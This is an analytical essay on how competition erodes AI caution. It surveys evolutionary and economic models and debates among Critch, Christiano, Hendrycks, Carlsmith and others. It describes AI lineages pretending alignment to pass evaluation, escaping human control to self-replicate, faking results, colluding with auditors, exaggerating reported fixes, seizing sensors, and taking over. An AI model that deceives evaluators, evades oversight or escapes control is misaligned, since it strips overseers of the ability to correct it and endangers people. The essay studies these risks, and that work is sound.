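Leike wrote that companies in a very competitive market can't afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. In the share model, such a rule removes the cost it covers from *g*. It isn't obvious from the size of the taxes which rule does the most good, because the remaining choices interact.

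Suppose a rule requires every firm in the table to use an aligned system. The most careless legal configuration is worth 127, and the fully cautious share still falls to a tenth in about 9 periods, compared with 8 without a rule. If the rule instead limits all agents to small fixes, the most careless configuration is worth 110, and the fall takes 23 periods. If it requires review everywhere, the most a firm can get by being careless in other ways is 104, and the fall takes 56 periods. Requiring review slows the fall most because it also removes most of the pressure on scope. The alignment tax remains, and firms under the rule still lose share as fast as before to any rival it doesn't cover.

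Liability makes a firm pay for damage that clients and third parties would otherwise bear, which the 127 for unreviewed projects leaves out. Suppose that damage comes to 15 points and that reviewers would prevent nearly all of it. If courts made the firm pay, unreviewed projects would be worth 112 to it, against 102 with review, and reviewing firms would take 23 periods instead of 10 to fall to a tenth of the market. At 25 points of damage, the firm would gain nothing by dropping review. But a firm that can go bankrupt can pay no more than it owns, so liability is least effective against rare disasters, where review matters most.

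Taboga observes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public administrations need documented data handling, the ability to audit, and a supplier they can hold liable by contract. Model parameters downloaded from the internet come with none of this. These clients give careful suppliers a market of their own, but they are mostly buying accountability. A supplier could satisfy them with good records and an insurance policy without having any engineer check what its agents do.

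Where clients pay for review itself, the advantage of careless firms may shrink as those firms spread. They compete with one another for the clients who don't mind going without review, while clients who want it have fewer suppliers to choose from and pay them more. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, the advantage of one type of trader likewise falls linearly as its share grows, and the two types can end up coexisting. Suppose careless firms have a 20 percent advantage when they are rare and lose 2.5 percentage points of it for every 10 percent of the market they gain. Their advantage reaches zero at 80 percent of the market, and careful firms keep the other 20 percent as long as their clients keep paying for review.

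## An evolutionary model with three separate costs

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of the claim that natural selection favors AI over humans. He had read *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and thought that verbal arguments could not support so extreme a conclusion. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that any model should include two facts about people. They spread the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and they can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as they do with employees.

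In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Ely and Szentes model a market in which firms buy machines whose software divides their output between goods for people and more machines running the same software. A machine that puts slightly too much into copying itself multiplies faster than the others. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for such a machine, and it dies out. If they read it even slightly imperfectly, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This is because, as the excess copying gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), responding to an earlier draft, welcomed having "a model of some of these claims" but suggested that rising costs would slow the machines'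 growth.

Lo and Zhao's November 2026 model treats AI systems as competing lineages. It includes the first of Cowen's features but has no firms or prices. It has separate symbols for the cost of alignment, AI's independence from people and the cost of evaluating AI, so it is a useful test of how well a formal model can keep such costs apart.

### Lineages and shared failures

The individual in the evolutionary model is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that share inherited behavior form a lineage, such as one company's model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes from a few months to a year. During each cycle, instances earn revenue and other resources that support instances in the next cycle.

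An aligned instance spends a share *c* of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends everything on copying itself. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*). If every cycle were normal and nobody rewarded alignment, the model would reduce to the simple share model with *g* = 1/(1 − *c*). Aligned instances would then fall from half the population to a tenth in about 21 cycles if *c* were 10 percent, and in about 109 if *c* were 2 percent.

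However, with probability *p*, a cycle brings a shock that hits every instance in a lineage at once, because they share software, hardware or a power supply. The lineage may be able to restore itself, which gives each instance *h*(AI) copies in the next cycle. People may also restore an instance, which adds *h*(human) copies. They restore aligned instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. They choose at random when *s* = 1/2 and make no mistakes when *s* = 1. For example, Waymo's cars all lost access to California's freeways at once, and whether they return depends on what people think of their driving.

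A lineage can gain from hedging against such shocks. In the companion paper *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine a world that rewards one action in 80 percent of generations and another in the remaining 20 percent. Only instances that took the rewarded action leave copies. A lineage that always takes the first action has an 80 percent chance of success in each generation, but it dies out the first time the second action is rewarded. If a lineage instead has 80 percent of its instances take the first action and 20 percent take the second, only 68 percent succeed on average, but the lineage survives. If each successful instance leaves two copies, this lineage grows by about 21 percent per generation in the long run.

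### The growth equation

In Lo and Zhao's model, suppose that a share *f* of a lineage's instances are aligned and that people reward nobody in normal times. The lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

*I*(*f*) = *p* × ln[*h*(AI) + *h*(human) × (*sf* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*))] + (1 − *p*) × ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)].

The first term covers shocks. The expression *sf* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) is the fraction of instances that people restore, which rises with *f* whenever *s* is above 1/2. The second term covers normal cycles, where alignment only reduces the number of copies. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so one disastrous cycle can cancel the growth from many good ones.

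Natural selection favors the *f* that makes *I*(*f*) largest. Setting the slope to zero gives

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*) × [*h*(AI)/*h*(human)]/(2*s* − 1),

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge. It is large when shocks are common and alignment is cheap. The second is leakage, the help that self-directed instances get by mistake. The third is substitution, because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of people's goodwill. If people choose blindly, selection eliminates alignment altogether. Aligned and self-directed instances then get the same help, and only the aligned ones pay for it.

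Lo and Zhao give an example in which shocks come once in 50 cycles (*p* = 0.02) and alignment takes 10 percent of an instance's resources. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once *h*(AI)/*h*(human) reaches 0.02/(0.98 × 0.10), or about 0.20. If alignment took 2 percent, the threshold would be 0.02/(0.98 × 0.02), or about 1.02. The table gives both cases, and its other entries are calculated from the same formulas.

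| With a shock every 50 cycles | *c* = 10% | *c* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned share with perfect targeting and no self-restoration | 20% | 100% |
| Targeting accuracy needed for any alignment, with no self-restoration | above 86% | above 66% |
| *h*(AI)/*h*(human) at which alignment disappears, with perfect targeting | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Aligned share at 95% accuracy and *h*(AI)/*h*(human) of 0.1 | 4% | 84% |

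At the higher cost, a lineage has no evolutionary reason to serve people if it can restore itself a fifth as well as they can, while at the lower cost it would have to restore itself slightly better than they can. An error in estimating *c* therefore matters a great deal. So does an error in *p*, and Lo and Zhao have no record of suitable failures from which to estimate it.

Rewards in normal times can matter more than rescue after shocks. Suppose people give the instances they favor extra resources worth a share *B* of a normal cycle's yield. If (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, selection favors full alignment, even if shocks are rare. With an accuracy *s* of 95 percent and a *c* of 10 percent, a reward of about 11 percent is enough. This part of the model is closest to Cowen's first request. It is probably also more realistic than the rescue part, because customers choose AI systems every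 day but rarely rescue them from disasters.

### Switching to self-reliance

In the formula, the ability to recover without people requires no investment. In another version of the model, a lineage has to invest part of its yield in that ability, for instance by buying spare servers. Each unit of yield spent on serving people brings (2*s* − 1) × *h*(human)/*c* units of extra restoration after a shock, while each unit invested in self-reliance brings ζ units. The fastest-growing lineage puts everything it spends on protection into whichever brings more.

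With perfect targeting and a *c* of 10 percent, the switch comes when ζ passes 10 × *h*(human). Just below that point, the best lineage is 20 percent aligned and so spends 2 percent of its yield on people. Just above it, the best lineage spends the same 2 percent on self-reliance, and none of it is aligned. At a *c* of 2 percent, the switch comes at 50 × *h*(human). Steady progress in automatic repair could therefore have no visible effect on alignment for years and then eliminate it.

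Alignment can also fade without new technology if a fixed amount of human help is divided among a growing number of instances. If *h*(AI)/*h*(human) is 0.02 today and the AI population grows tenfold, each instance gets a tenth as much human help, the ratio rises to 0.20, and alignment disappears in the 10 percent example. This dilution applies to help that people must divide, such as an engineer's hours, but not to a software patch that repairs every copy at once.

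### Who pays for the evaluation

Someone has to find out which systems are aligned. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who evaluate AI systems before helping them and those who help at random. Evaluating reduces the growth of the first group by *c*(T), where T stands for targeting. The AI systems face the average accuracy of the two groups. The evaluators' advantage in growth over everybody else is

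κ × Λ × *f*\* × β − *c*(T),

where β is the benefit of aligned AI activity to people, Λ is how much influence AI has on their lives, and κ is the share of the benefit that only evaluators receive.

If κ is zero, everyone enjoys the benefit but only evaluators bear the cost, so their share of the population always shrinks. Such a benefit is a public good, like street lighting, which also helps people who did not pay for it. As evaluators become rarer, average accuracy falls, and selection stops favoring alignment.

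If evaluators keep some of the benefit for themselves, evaluation can spread, but only once enough people already do it. Suppose a shock comes every 50 cycles, evaluators never err and lineages cannot restore themselves. When *c* is 10 percent, selection does not favor any alignment until 71 percent of people evaluate. When *c* is 2 percent, the threshold is 33 percent. Below these thresholds, evaluators bear *c*(T) and get nothing in return.

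Taken literally, the model implies an extremely slow decline, because people inherit the habit. If evaluating reduced growth by 1 percent per human generation and brought no private benefit, the evaluators' share would take about 130 generations, more than three thousand years, to fall from 90 to 71 percent. The argument is more worrying if people copy their neighbors, as when a customer stops reading safety audits because nobody else reads them. A government could avoid the problem by paying inspectors out of taxes, since nobody could then benefit without contributing.

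### Penalties, and how much alignment is enough

While people still control which systems run, they can also punish those that seem to act for themselves. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance that evaluators judge self-directed loses a share of its copies. Some lineages respond by serving people, some by pretending to, and some by copying themselves outside human control. In one example, serving people takes 10 percent of a lineage's resources, pretending takes 15 percent and escaping takes 20 percent, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Lineages that genuinely serve people grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's copies. Selfish lineages grow faster under a lighter penalty, and pretenders do under a heavier one because they always pass evaluation, while honest instances are sometimes punished by mistake.

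Partial alignment may also not be enough to save the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI activity helps the population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. If the influence of AI can grow without limit and the two effects are equally strong, humans need more than half of AI activity to be aligned, so the 20 percent in the table would not be enough. But a lineage that cannot restore itself can't drive humans to extinction, because it would lose the people who restore it as the population shrank.

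Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration. With no rewards and no self-restoration, the aligned share was high enough for human survival in 2.4 percent of the combinations. A reward of 20 percent of normal yield raised this to 36.4 percent, and more favorable ranges for four of the parameters raised it to 99.7 percent. The exercise shows which assumptions matter, but Lo and Zhao warn that the figures are not probabilities of any future.

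### How the parameters relate to the three costs

The cost *c* resembles an alignment tax because it slows the growth of aligned instances. But it is the cost of serving people in general, not the system's owner. A coding agent that does exactly what its owner wants counts as self-directed in this model, however honest it is, if the owner spends all the proceeds on more copies. An alignment tax can also be negative, while *c* is always positive. The closest counterpart to the tax is the net cost *c* − (2*s* − 1)*B*, which is negative when the rewards for service exceed *c*.

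Brennan and colleagues come closer to modeling the alignment tax. Their agents must often choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, so good conduct means fewer completed tasks. An agent that always puts the task first does best in a test environment that rewards only completion, but its lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. An agent that trades one off against the other at a fixed rate will break any rule if the task is valuable enough.

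Lo and Zhao's *h*(AI), which they call "autonomous" restoration, measures recovery without people after a shared failure, whereas the autonomy premium concerns scope of action. The software firm could give its agents three-week projects and a budget even though they might have no way to reinstall themselves after their data center failed, while a program with a very narrow scope can have excellent automatic backups.

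Wider scope would enter the model as a larger *m*, since agents that take on bigger projects earn more in normal times. But *m* does not appear in the formula for *f*\*, so wider scope has no direct effect on the aligned share if it multiplies the earnings of aligned and self-directed instances equally. It would still help an AI population outgrow humans without their support. If self-directed instances gained more from wider scope than aligned ones, *c* would rise.

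The cost *c*(T) falls on the people who evaluate AI, so unlike the human-oversight cost, it puts no firm at a disadvantage against its rivals. A reviewer also stops a bad decision before it takes effect, while an evaluator decides afterwards which systems deserve help. Mistaken penalties from human oversight do slow the growth of AI lineages. With a 30 percent penalty and one misjudgment in ten, a lineage that serves people loses 3 percent of its copies per cycle, which resembles the loss when reviewers reject good work.

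Putting the software firm's figures into the model would therefore be a mistake. For instance, review lowers the value of whole projects by 25 points, but that reduction is not *c*, *h*(AI) or *c*(T).

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so some can be aligned while others are not. Lo and Zhao also work out the opposite extreme, in which all instances do the same thing in any one cycle. The lineage can then no longer hedge, and selection favors either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting and a *c* of 10 percent, the ratio *h*(AI)/*h*(human) at which alignment disappears falls from 0.20 to about 0.006. With a *c* of 2 percent, it falls from 1.02 to 0.59. Copies of one model probably lie somewhere between the extremes, since they share their training but respond to different users.

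The results also describe the end point of selection, which may take too long to reach to matter. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of the period after human control ends, the typical population needed 600 to 2,200 AI cycles to come close to its final aligned share. At 50 cycles per human generation, that is 12 to 45 generations, or at least three centuries. Training could change AI behavior much sooner. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a second companion paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), finds that lineages can adapt faster than selection alone allows if they learn and pass on what they learned, and faster still if they also search among variants of themselves. If the measure guiding the search is wrong, more search leads them to the wrong behavior sooner.

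Lo and Zhao acknowledge that in reality the organizations that develop and deploy AI also do much of the selection. A company can withdraw a profitable model that embarrasses it, and a buyer can refuse a cheap one. According to *The Selfish Machine*, even ruthless market competition need not favor selfish AI because of such deliberate planning, though AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. The evolutionary model also leaves out Cowen's contracts, since its AI instances inherit a fixed tendency to serve people and cannot respond to an offer of better terms.

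Lo and Zhao's model also gives more optimistic results about imperfect evaluation than Ely and Szentes's earlier market model, because the two differ in how small faults are punished. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage that is self-directed 1 percent more often loses human help in proportion, so targeting that is 90 percent accurate can sustain some alignment. In Ely and Szentes's model, a small enough fault goes almost unpunished and keeps most of its advantage, so even 99.9 percent accuracy is not enough. An agent that takes on slightly more work than it can do well is much harder to catch than one that deletes a client's records, so evaluators who are accurate about serious faults may still let small ones spread.

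## Which costs the published arguments rely on

Most published arguments about AI competition contain no equations, so readers have to infer from the examples which cost of caution each argument relies on. The distinction matters because reducing one cost can leave the others unchanged.

### Critch's production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published four versions of a story about a "production web." In the first, AI systems take over the work of managers, and companies that keep human managers lose ground to those that don't. The automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with one another. Their human board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies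 out.

The other versions change who does what. In one, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce stays the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process," meaning one whose outcome hardly depends on who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave. Similarly, changing the conditions under which all companies compete might be easier than making one company more careful.

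Paul Christiano replied that the companies in the story fail because their AI systems are badly aligned with their owners. He wrote that an aligned firm "will also be fully-automated" and will produce about as efficiently as the others. Competition may force firms to produce and reinvest as much as they can, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. Christiano asked when an aligned firm would stop benefiting its shareholders, and why its automated chief executive would not work to secure drinking water if people were running out.

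Critch's argument relies on the cost of oversight by a company's board. At first the board meets the automated chief executive regularly to correct it. This "slow and bureaucratic check-in process" makes the company sluggish, so the board tells the AI to act without it. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all keep the meetings, but they fail to reach a deal, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle.

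Christiano and Critch mostly discuss different costs. Christiano claims that the alignment tax is small. In the invented table of eight configurations, his aligned, fully automated firm is worth 127, compared with 130 for an unaligned one. Critch's board faces the human-oversight cost. Dropping its meetings raises the firm's value from 102 to 127, and the board would be tempted to do this even if the alignment tax were zero. Christiano can therefore be right that aligned firms compete well even if Critch is right that firms with attentive boards do not.

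### Whether a lost check-in lowers alignment

They do disagree about what happens after the meetings stop. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is unsafe to round "almost aligned" up to "aligned." He notes that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This arithmetic applies if each decision preserves 99.99 percent of the remaining alignment and nothing restores what is lost. Half the alignment would then be gone after about 7,000 decisions. If a meeting fully restored it every 1,000 decisions, alignment would never fall below 90 percent.

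Christiano answered that a system which stays aligned only under constant supervision was never aligned. He considers an AI misaligned if it takes its owner's property and gives it back only because the owner checks every day, or if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. In his view, the board's mistake was to install such a system, and better alignment research would have given the board an alternative.

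Another participant suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. Critch's description fits if a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, since the system was then only slightly misaligned, while Christiano's fits better if the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system. The amount of work also affects competition between firms. A company that stopped all work for a two-day review every year would lose about half a percent of its working time, which few rivals could exploit. Critch's story therefore works only if the system goes astray quickly enough to require frequent meetings, but not so visibly that the board insists on keeping them.

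An AI chief executive that never drifts from its goal could still harm shareholders if that goal is the share price. One commenter gave the example of a company that raises its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. The company might also ruin a competitor whose shares the same people own. Shareholders would need laws against pollution and fraud, because a more obedient AI would pursue the share price even more faithfully.

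### How small the loss of efficiency is

Christiano's confidence that aligned systems can keep up draws on a 2012 argument by Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI. Shulman imagined two civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the first could spread almost as fast by postponing the happy lives until its probes had reached the most distant galaxies. Each probe would only have to carry some extra instructions, which might slow it by a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

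In an endless universe, even that delay would eventually decide the race. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so selection has limited time to work. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about such races, agreed with the reasoning but said it requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

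Shulman's estimate of one trillionth covers only the alignment tax. His probes act for billions of years without anyone reviewing their decisions. A probe 10 light-years from home that asked permission for its next step would wait at least 20 years for the answer, and a civilization that required such permission would lose badly to one that did not. The argument therefore supports Christiano's point about aligned firms, but it does not show that a firm could stay competitive while its board continued to review decisions.

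Christiano also considered a case in which one person reinvests 95 percent of their income while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested. In that case, the person's wealth grows by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900 times, and their share falls by 31 percent. He noted that ordinary taxes already move more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Feeding and housing people therefore creates very little selection pressure, but the example doesn't include any loss from waiting for people to make decisions.

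Critch accepted that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but he saw danger in the early years. He described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficient business makes the whole culture more productive, and the other culture lets a similar group grow to keep up. No single step is large enough to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why such a group would grow faster than people who care about human welfare but also invest their money to gain influence.

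Critch replied that the business-minded groups in the two cultures might cooperate with each other better than the cultures do. Christiano doubted this because selection would not favor an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free over one that charged for them. Critch's example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less because both gain is ordinary bargaining, which firms with better values can also do. Skipping check-ins remains the most convincing source of the advantage, and the time it saves is a human-oversight cost.

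### Cheaper alignment or common limits

Critch argued that large technology companies already have reasons to make their systems do what they want, so an additional researcher would help more by studying how companies and countries can bargain over AI. Christiano thought that alignment research was the easier way to make progress, and he was skeptical of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch recommended.

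Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought bargaining was more feasible than Critch's story implies, provided alignment works. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and each could bear a large tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. If their AI advisers told them honestly that the race would kill them too, they would have the same reason to stop as to avoid nuclear war. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them. Critch was less hopeful, putting the chance of two or more cultures racing each other into extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent.

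Each proposal addresses a different part of Critch's story. Alignment research would reduce the harm that follows when boards drop their meetings, but it would not stop boards from dropping them. An agreement to keep the meetings would remove the competitive reason to drop them, but only if each company could confirm that the others were keeping theirs. Shulman's argument connects the two proposals, because governments would learn of the danger in time only if their advisers were honest. It also assumes that leaders would act on the advice, though leaders have ignored good advice before.

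### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* includes a story in which people hand over control to AI systems for several reasons at once. Companies stop reviewing the systems after going months or years without needing to correct them, which saves the human-oversight cost. They also give them open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, which brings an autonomy premium.

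Some companies then replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law," and agents under the weaker rule outperform the others because they have more options. The advantage comes from widening the agent's scope of action to include crimes. It isn't an alignment tax, because an agent that breaks the law at its owner's wish is doing what its owner intends. Gwern's argument that extra options can't hurt an agent that chooses well applies here with the same limits, since the firm may misjudge the chance of a fine or lose clients who hear of the rule.

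Hendrycks also stresses speed. Computer chips work at least a million times as fast as neurons, so one second of human thought would correspond to about 11 days for an AI thinking at that speed. AI systems could also change themselves many times an hour. Fast thinking raises the cost of waiting for a person, but fast adaptation doesn't necessarily make a small alignment tax more dangerous. In the earlier share model, a 3-point tax took 94 periods to cut the careful firms' share from 50 to 10 percent, which would be less than two years if a period lasted a week. But a period is the time a firm needs to turn its earnings into new business, and rewriting an agent's code every hour doesn't bring in clients or build data centers any sooner.

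His military example combines the costs of review and narrow scope. Commanders expect certain defeat if they withhold autonomy from their AI weapons, and a 10 percent chance of losing control of the weapons if they grant it. If autonomy would otherwise ensure victory, they will grant it unless losing control is at least ten times as bad for them as losing the war. For humanity as a whole, losing control could be far more than ten times as bad as one side's defeat. The weapons in this example could be as well aligned as anyone knows how to make them.

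Hendrycks needs a positive alignment tax only for the further claim that selfish AI systems will outcompete those that care about people. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute this claim in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. The case they consider dangerous is an AI that copies itself without supervision, which they compare to an animal that has gone feral.

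Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection, arguing that selection works badly against a trait that an intelligent creature can hide. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, and a selfish AI could behave well while its developers were watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers noticing and correcting the trend.

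The comparison with domestication is reassuring only about traits that the breeder can observe. A dog breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a company that buys a coding agent sees mostly finished work and invoices. If it chooses agents by how many faults they report fixing, it will favor agents that exaggerate a little, much like the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model.

It also does not address the other two costs. *The Selfish Machine* warns that "domesticated" does not mean "safe," since an army could breed AI weapons for lethality. A loyal system with wide scope and no reviewer would also count as domesticated. Still, the idea of going feral suggests a precaution, which is to withhold agents' authority to copy or retrain themselves. The software firm's agents don't need that authority to move an online shop to a new payment system, so the firm would lose very little of its autonomy premium.

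### When people can judge only results

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how things might go wrong. AI systems come to run factories, investments and military planning, and people stop understanding the designs and plans. They judge them by results instead, such as whether their savings grow and whether their cities survive in war games. Some systems learn to fake good results. For example, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with the auditors who value its output.

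People respond sensibly by penalizing systems whose reports turn out to be false, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for a long time, but it trains the systems to prevent any bad report from appearing. Eventually the systems take over the sensors, feed them false data, and kill or disempower anyone who tries to intervene.

The people in the story lack a system of equal ability that actually tries to do what they want. The alignment tax is therefore close to the extreme that LessWrong contributors call "Max Tax." The problem looks like a human-oversight cost because people are too slow to evaluate the work, but more review would not help them. In the formula for the cost of review, *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, is close to zero here for the errors that matter, however long the reviewers take.

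The story also depends on a large autonomy premium between countries. For a while, people could still shut down the automated economy and find out what is going on, but a country that did so alone would accept "military irrelevance." Its own AI systems can show it forecasts of what would happen if China did not stop too. Countries strongly prefer safety rules that don't make them less competitive, so the rules they adopt do little to reduce their competitiveness.

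Christiano did not present this story as his prediction. In it, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected. He also left out the alignment research people would do during the crisis with the help of powerful AI, and thought the story would be much less frightening if the change took 30 years instead of 3. One reader compared it with Critch's story and found that they differ mainly in whether constant vigilance could work. In Critch's story, companies give up vigilance because it slows them down, so a binding agreement might save them. In Christiano's, people remain vigilant and fail anyway, so an agreement would help only by gaining time to solve alignment.

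### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019 Christiano set out a more hopeful argument, which he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians prove that one player can do at least as well as another by showing that the first could copy the second's strategy. Suppose that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems control 1 percent. People should then keep about 99 percent, because they could have their own AI systems copy any plan the unaligned systems have for gaining influence.

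Christiano treated this as an assumption to examine. It could fail if the alignment tax is high, because people's aligned AI systems would be less capable and couldn't carry out a rival's strategy as well. The other two costs could also make it fail, because copying a rival's strategy includes copying its speed. In the invented table, if people's systems are worth 127 and the unaligned ones 130, the unaligned share takes about 197 periods to rise from 1 to 50 percent, since ln 99 / ln(130/127) ≈ 197. If people also insist on review and narrow scope, their systems are worth 100, and the same rise takes only about 18 periods.

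People who rely on the strategy-stealing argument have to let their aligned systems act as freely as the unaligned ones, at least while the competition lasts. Critch's worry about lost check-ins then fully applies to them. They might avoid this by acting early, while they hold 99 percent of the resources, to stop the unaligned systems from growing at all.

People also cannot copy some strategies for reasons unrelated to caution. An engineered disease could kill people without harming machines, so people could not use the same weapon against an unaligned AI. Low alignment and oversight costs would not protect people from such an attack.

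### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treated the gain from autonomy separately from the difficulty of alignment in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. Developers become able to build, at an acceptable price, AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over the world would let them do (65 percent).
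2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 percent).
3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
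6. The loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Premise 2 depends mostly on the autonomy premium, because people want systems that plan and act if such systems earn more. Premise 3 resembles a claim that the alignment tax is large, though it also covers the case where nobody knows how to align such a system at all. Human oversight matters mainly in premises 4 and 5, where someone might notice the damage and stop it. The total probability is the product of the premises' probabilities, so certainty about premise 2 would raise it from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Evidence that cut premise 3 to 10 percent would instead lower it to 1.3 percent.

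Carlsmith gives usefulness as only one reason to expect the systems described in premise 2. The available training methods might produce planning agents even where developers wanted something simpler, and planning might emerge as a by-product of general ability. A small autonomy premium would not rule out either possibility, so Karnofsky's argument that tools can do most of the work of agents is a weaker objection to premise 2 than it seems.

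Competition is also less important in Carlsmith's argument than in Critch's story. A company with no rivals might still deploy a dangerous system because it misjudged the system or because other people would bear most of the harm. Competition makes deployment for either reason more likely by shortening the time for testing, so removing competition would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

### Gradual disempowerment

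Kulveit and colleagues attribute the pressure to the cost of human oversight, the gain from giving AI more of the work, and two further conditions that increase both. Their argument does not require an alignment tax, because it allows that every AI system may do what it is told.

One of these is a difference in regulation. Employers have to pay social contributions for human workers and follow rules on wages and safety, while few such requirements apply to AI systems. Suppose an engineer costs a firm $100 an hour, $25 of it in taxes and contributions, and an AI agent does the same work for $90. The firm saves $10 an hour by using the agent. Without the taxes and contributions, the engineer would cost $75, and the firm would lose $15 an hour by switching. Part of the measured autonomy premium would then come from tax law, and a government could remove that part by taxing both kinds of work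 equally.

People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A student who expects AI to write all code may not learn to program, which leaves firms with fewer people who can review code. Reviewers' pay then rises, which raises the human-oversight cost even before AI can do the job well.

Christiano's question to Critch applies here too, because AI systems that obey their owners should not leave the owners powerless. But most people own little. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American GDP goes to labor and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI takes over the work, people without shares lose most of their income and their influence over what companies produce, even if the AI systems do what shareholders want. The paper distinguishes a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from an extreme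 one in which AI operations outbid them for land and energy and they can't afford basic necessities.

A government could tax the profits and give everyone an income. The paper argues that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, which would no longer depend on its citizens either. Its main evidence is that "rentier states," which fund themselves from oil or similar income, tend to give their citizens less say. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway has exported large amounts of oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy. However, Norway was already a democracy before the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Voters who set up democratic control before the money arrives may keep it.

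Shulman's point about honest advisers is another possible objection. If AI systems warned governments and voters that they were losing control, people could act while they still had power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to act together even if everyone had good advice. The concern is plausible, and the tobacco industry, which they cite, did delay regulation for decades. But tobacco companies eventually lost many of those battles, and a delay prevents recovery only if the loss of power becomes permanent first.

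The paper doesn't estimate the size of any of the costs it describes, but it proposes measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. These would show how far people have already handed over decisions, but not how much a firm loses by keeping people involved, which is the figure needed to predict how much further the process will go.

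### Which remedy acts on which cost

Alignment research can reduce the alignment tax and make unreviewed systems less dangerous, but it can't speed up a board's review. Better review tools can reduce the human-oversight cost. For example, a reliable summary could let a board check a month of decisions in an hour. An honest system has to write that summary, so these tools also depend on alignment research.

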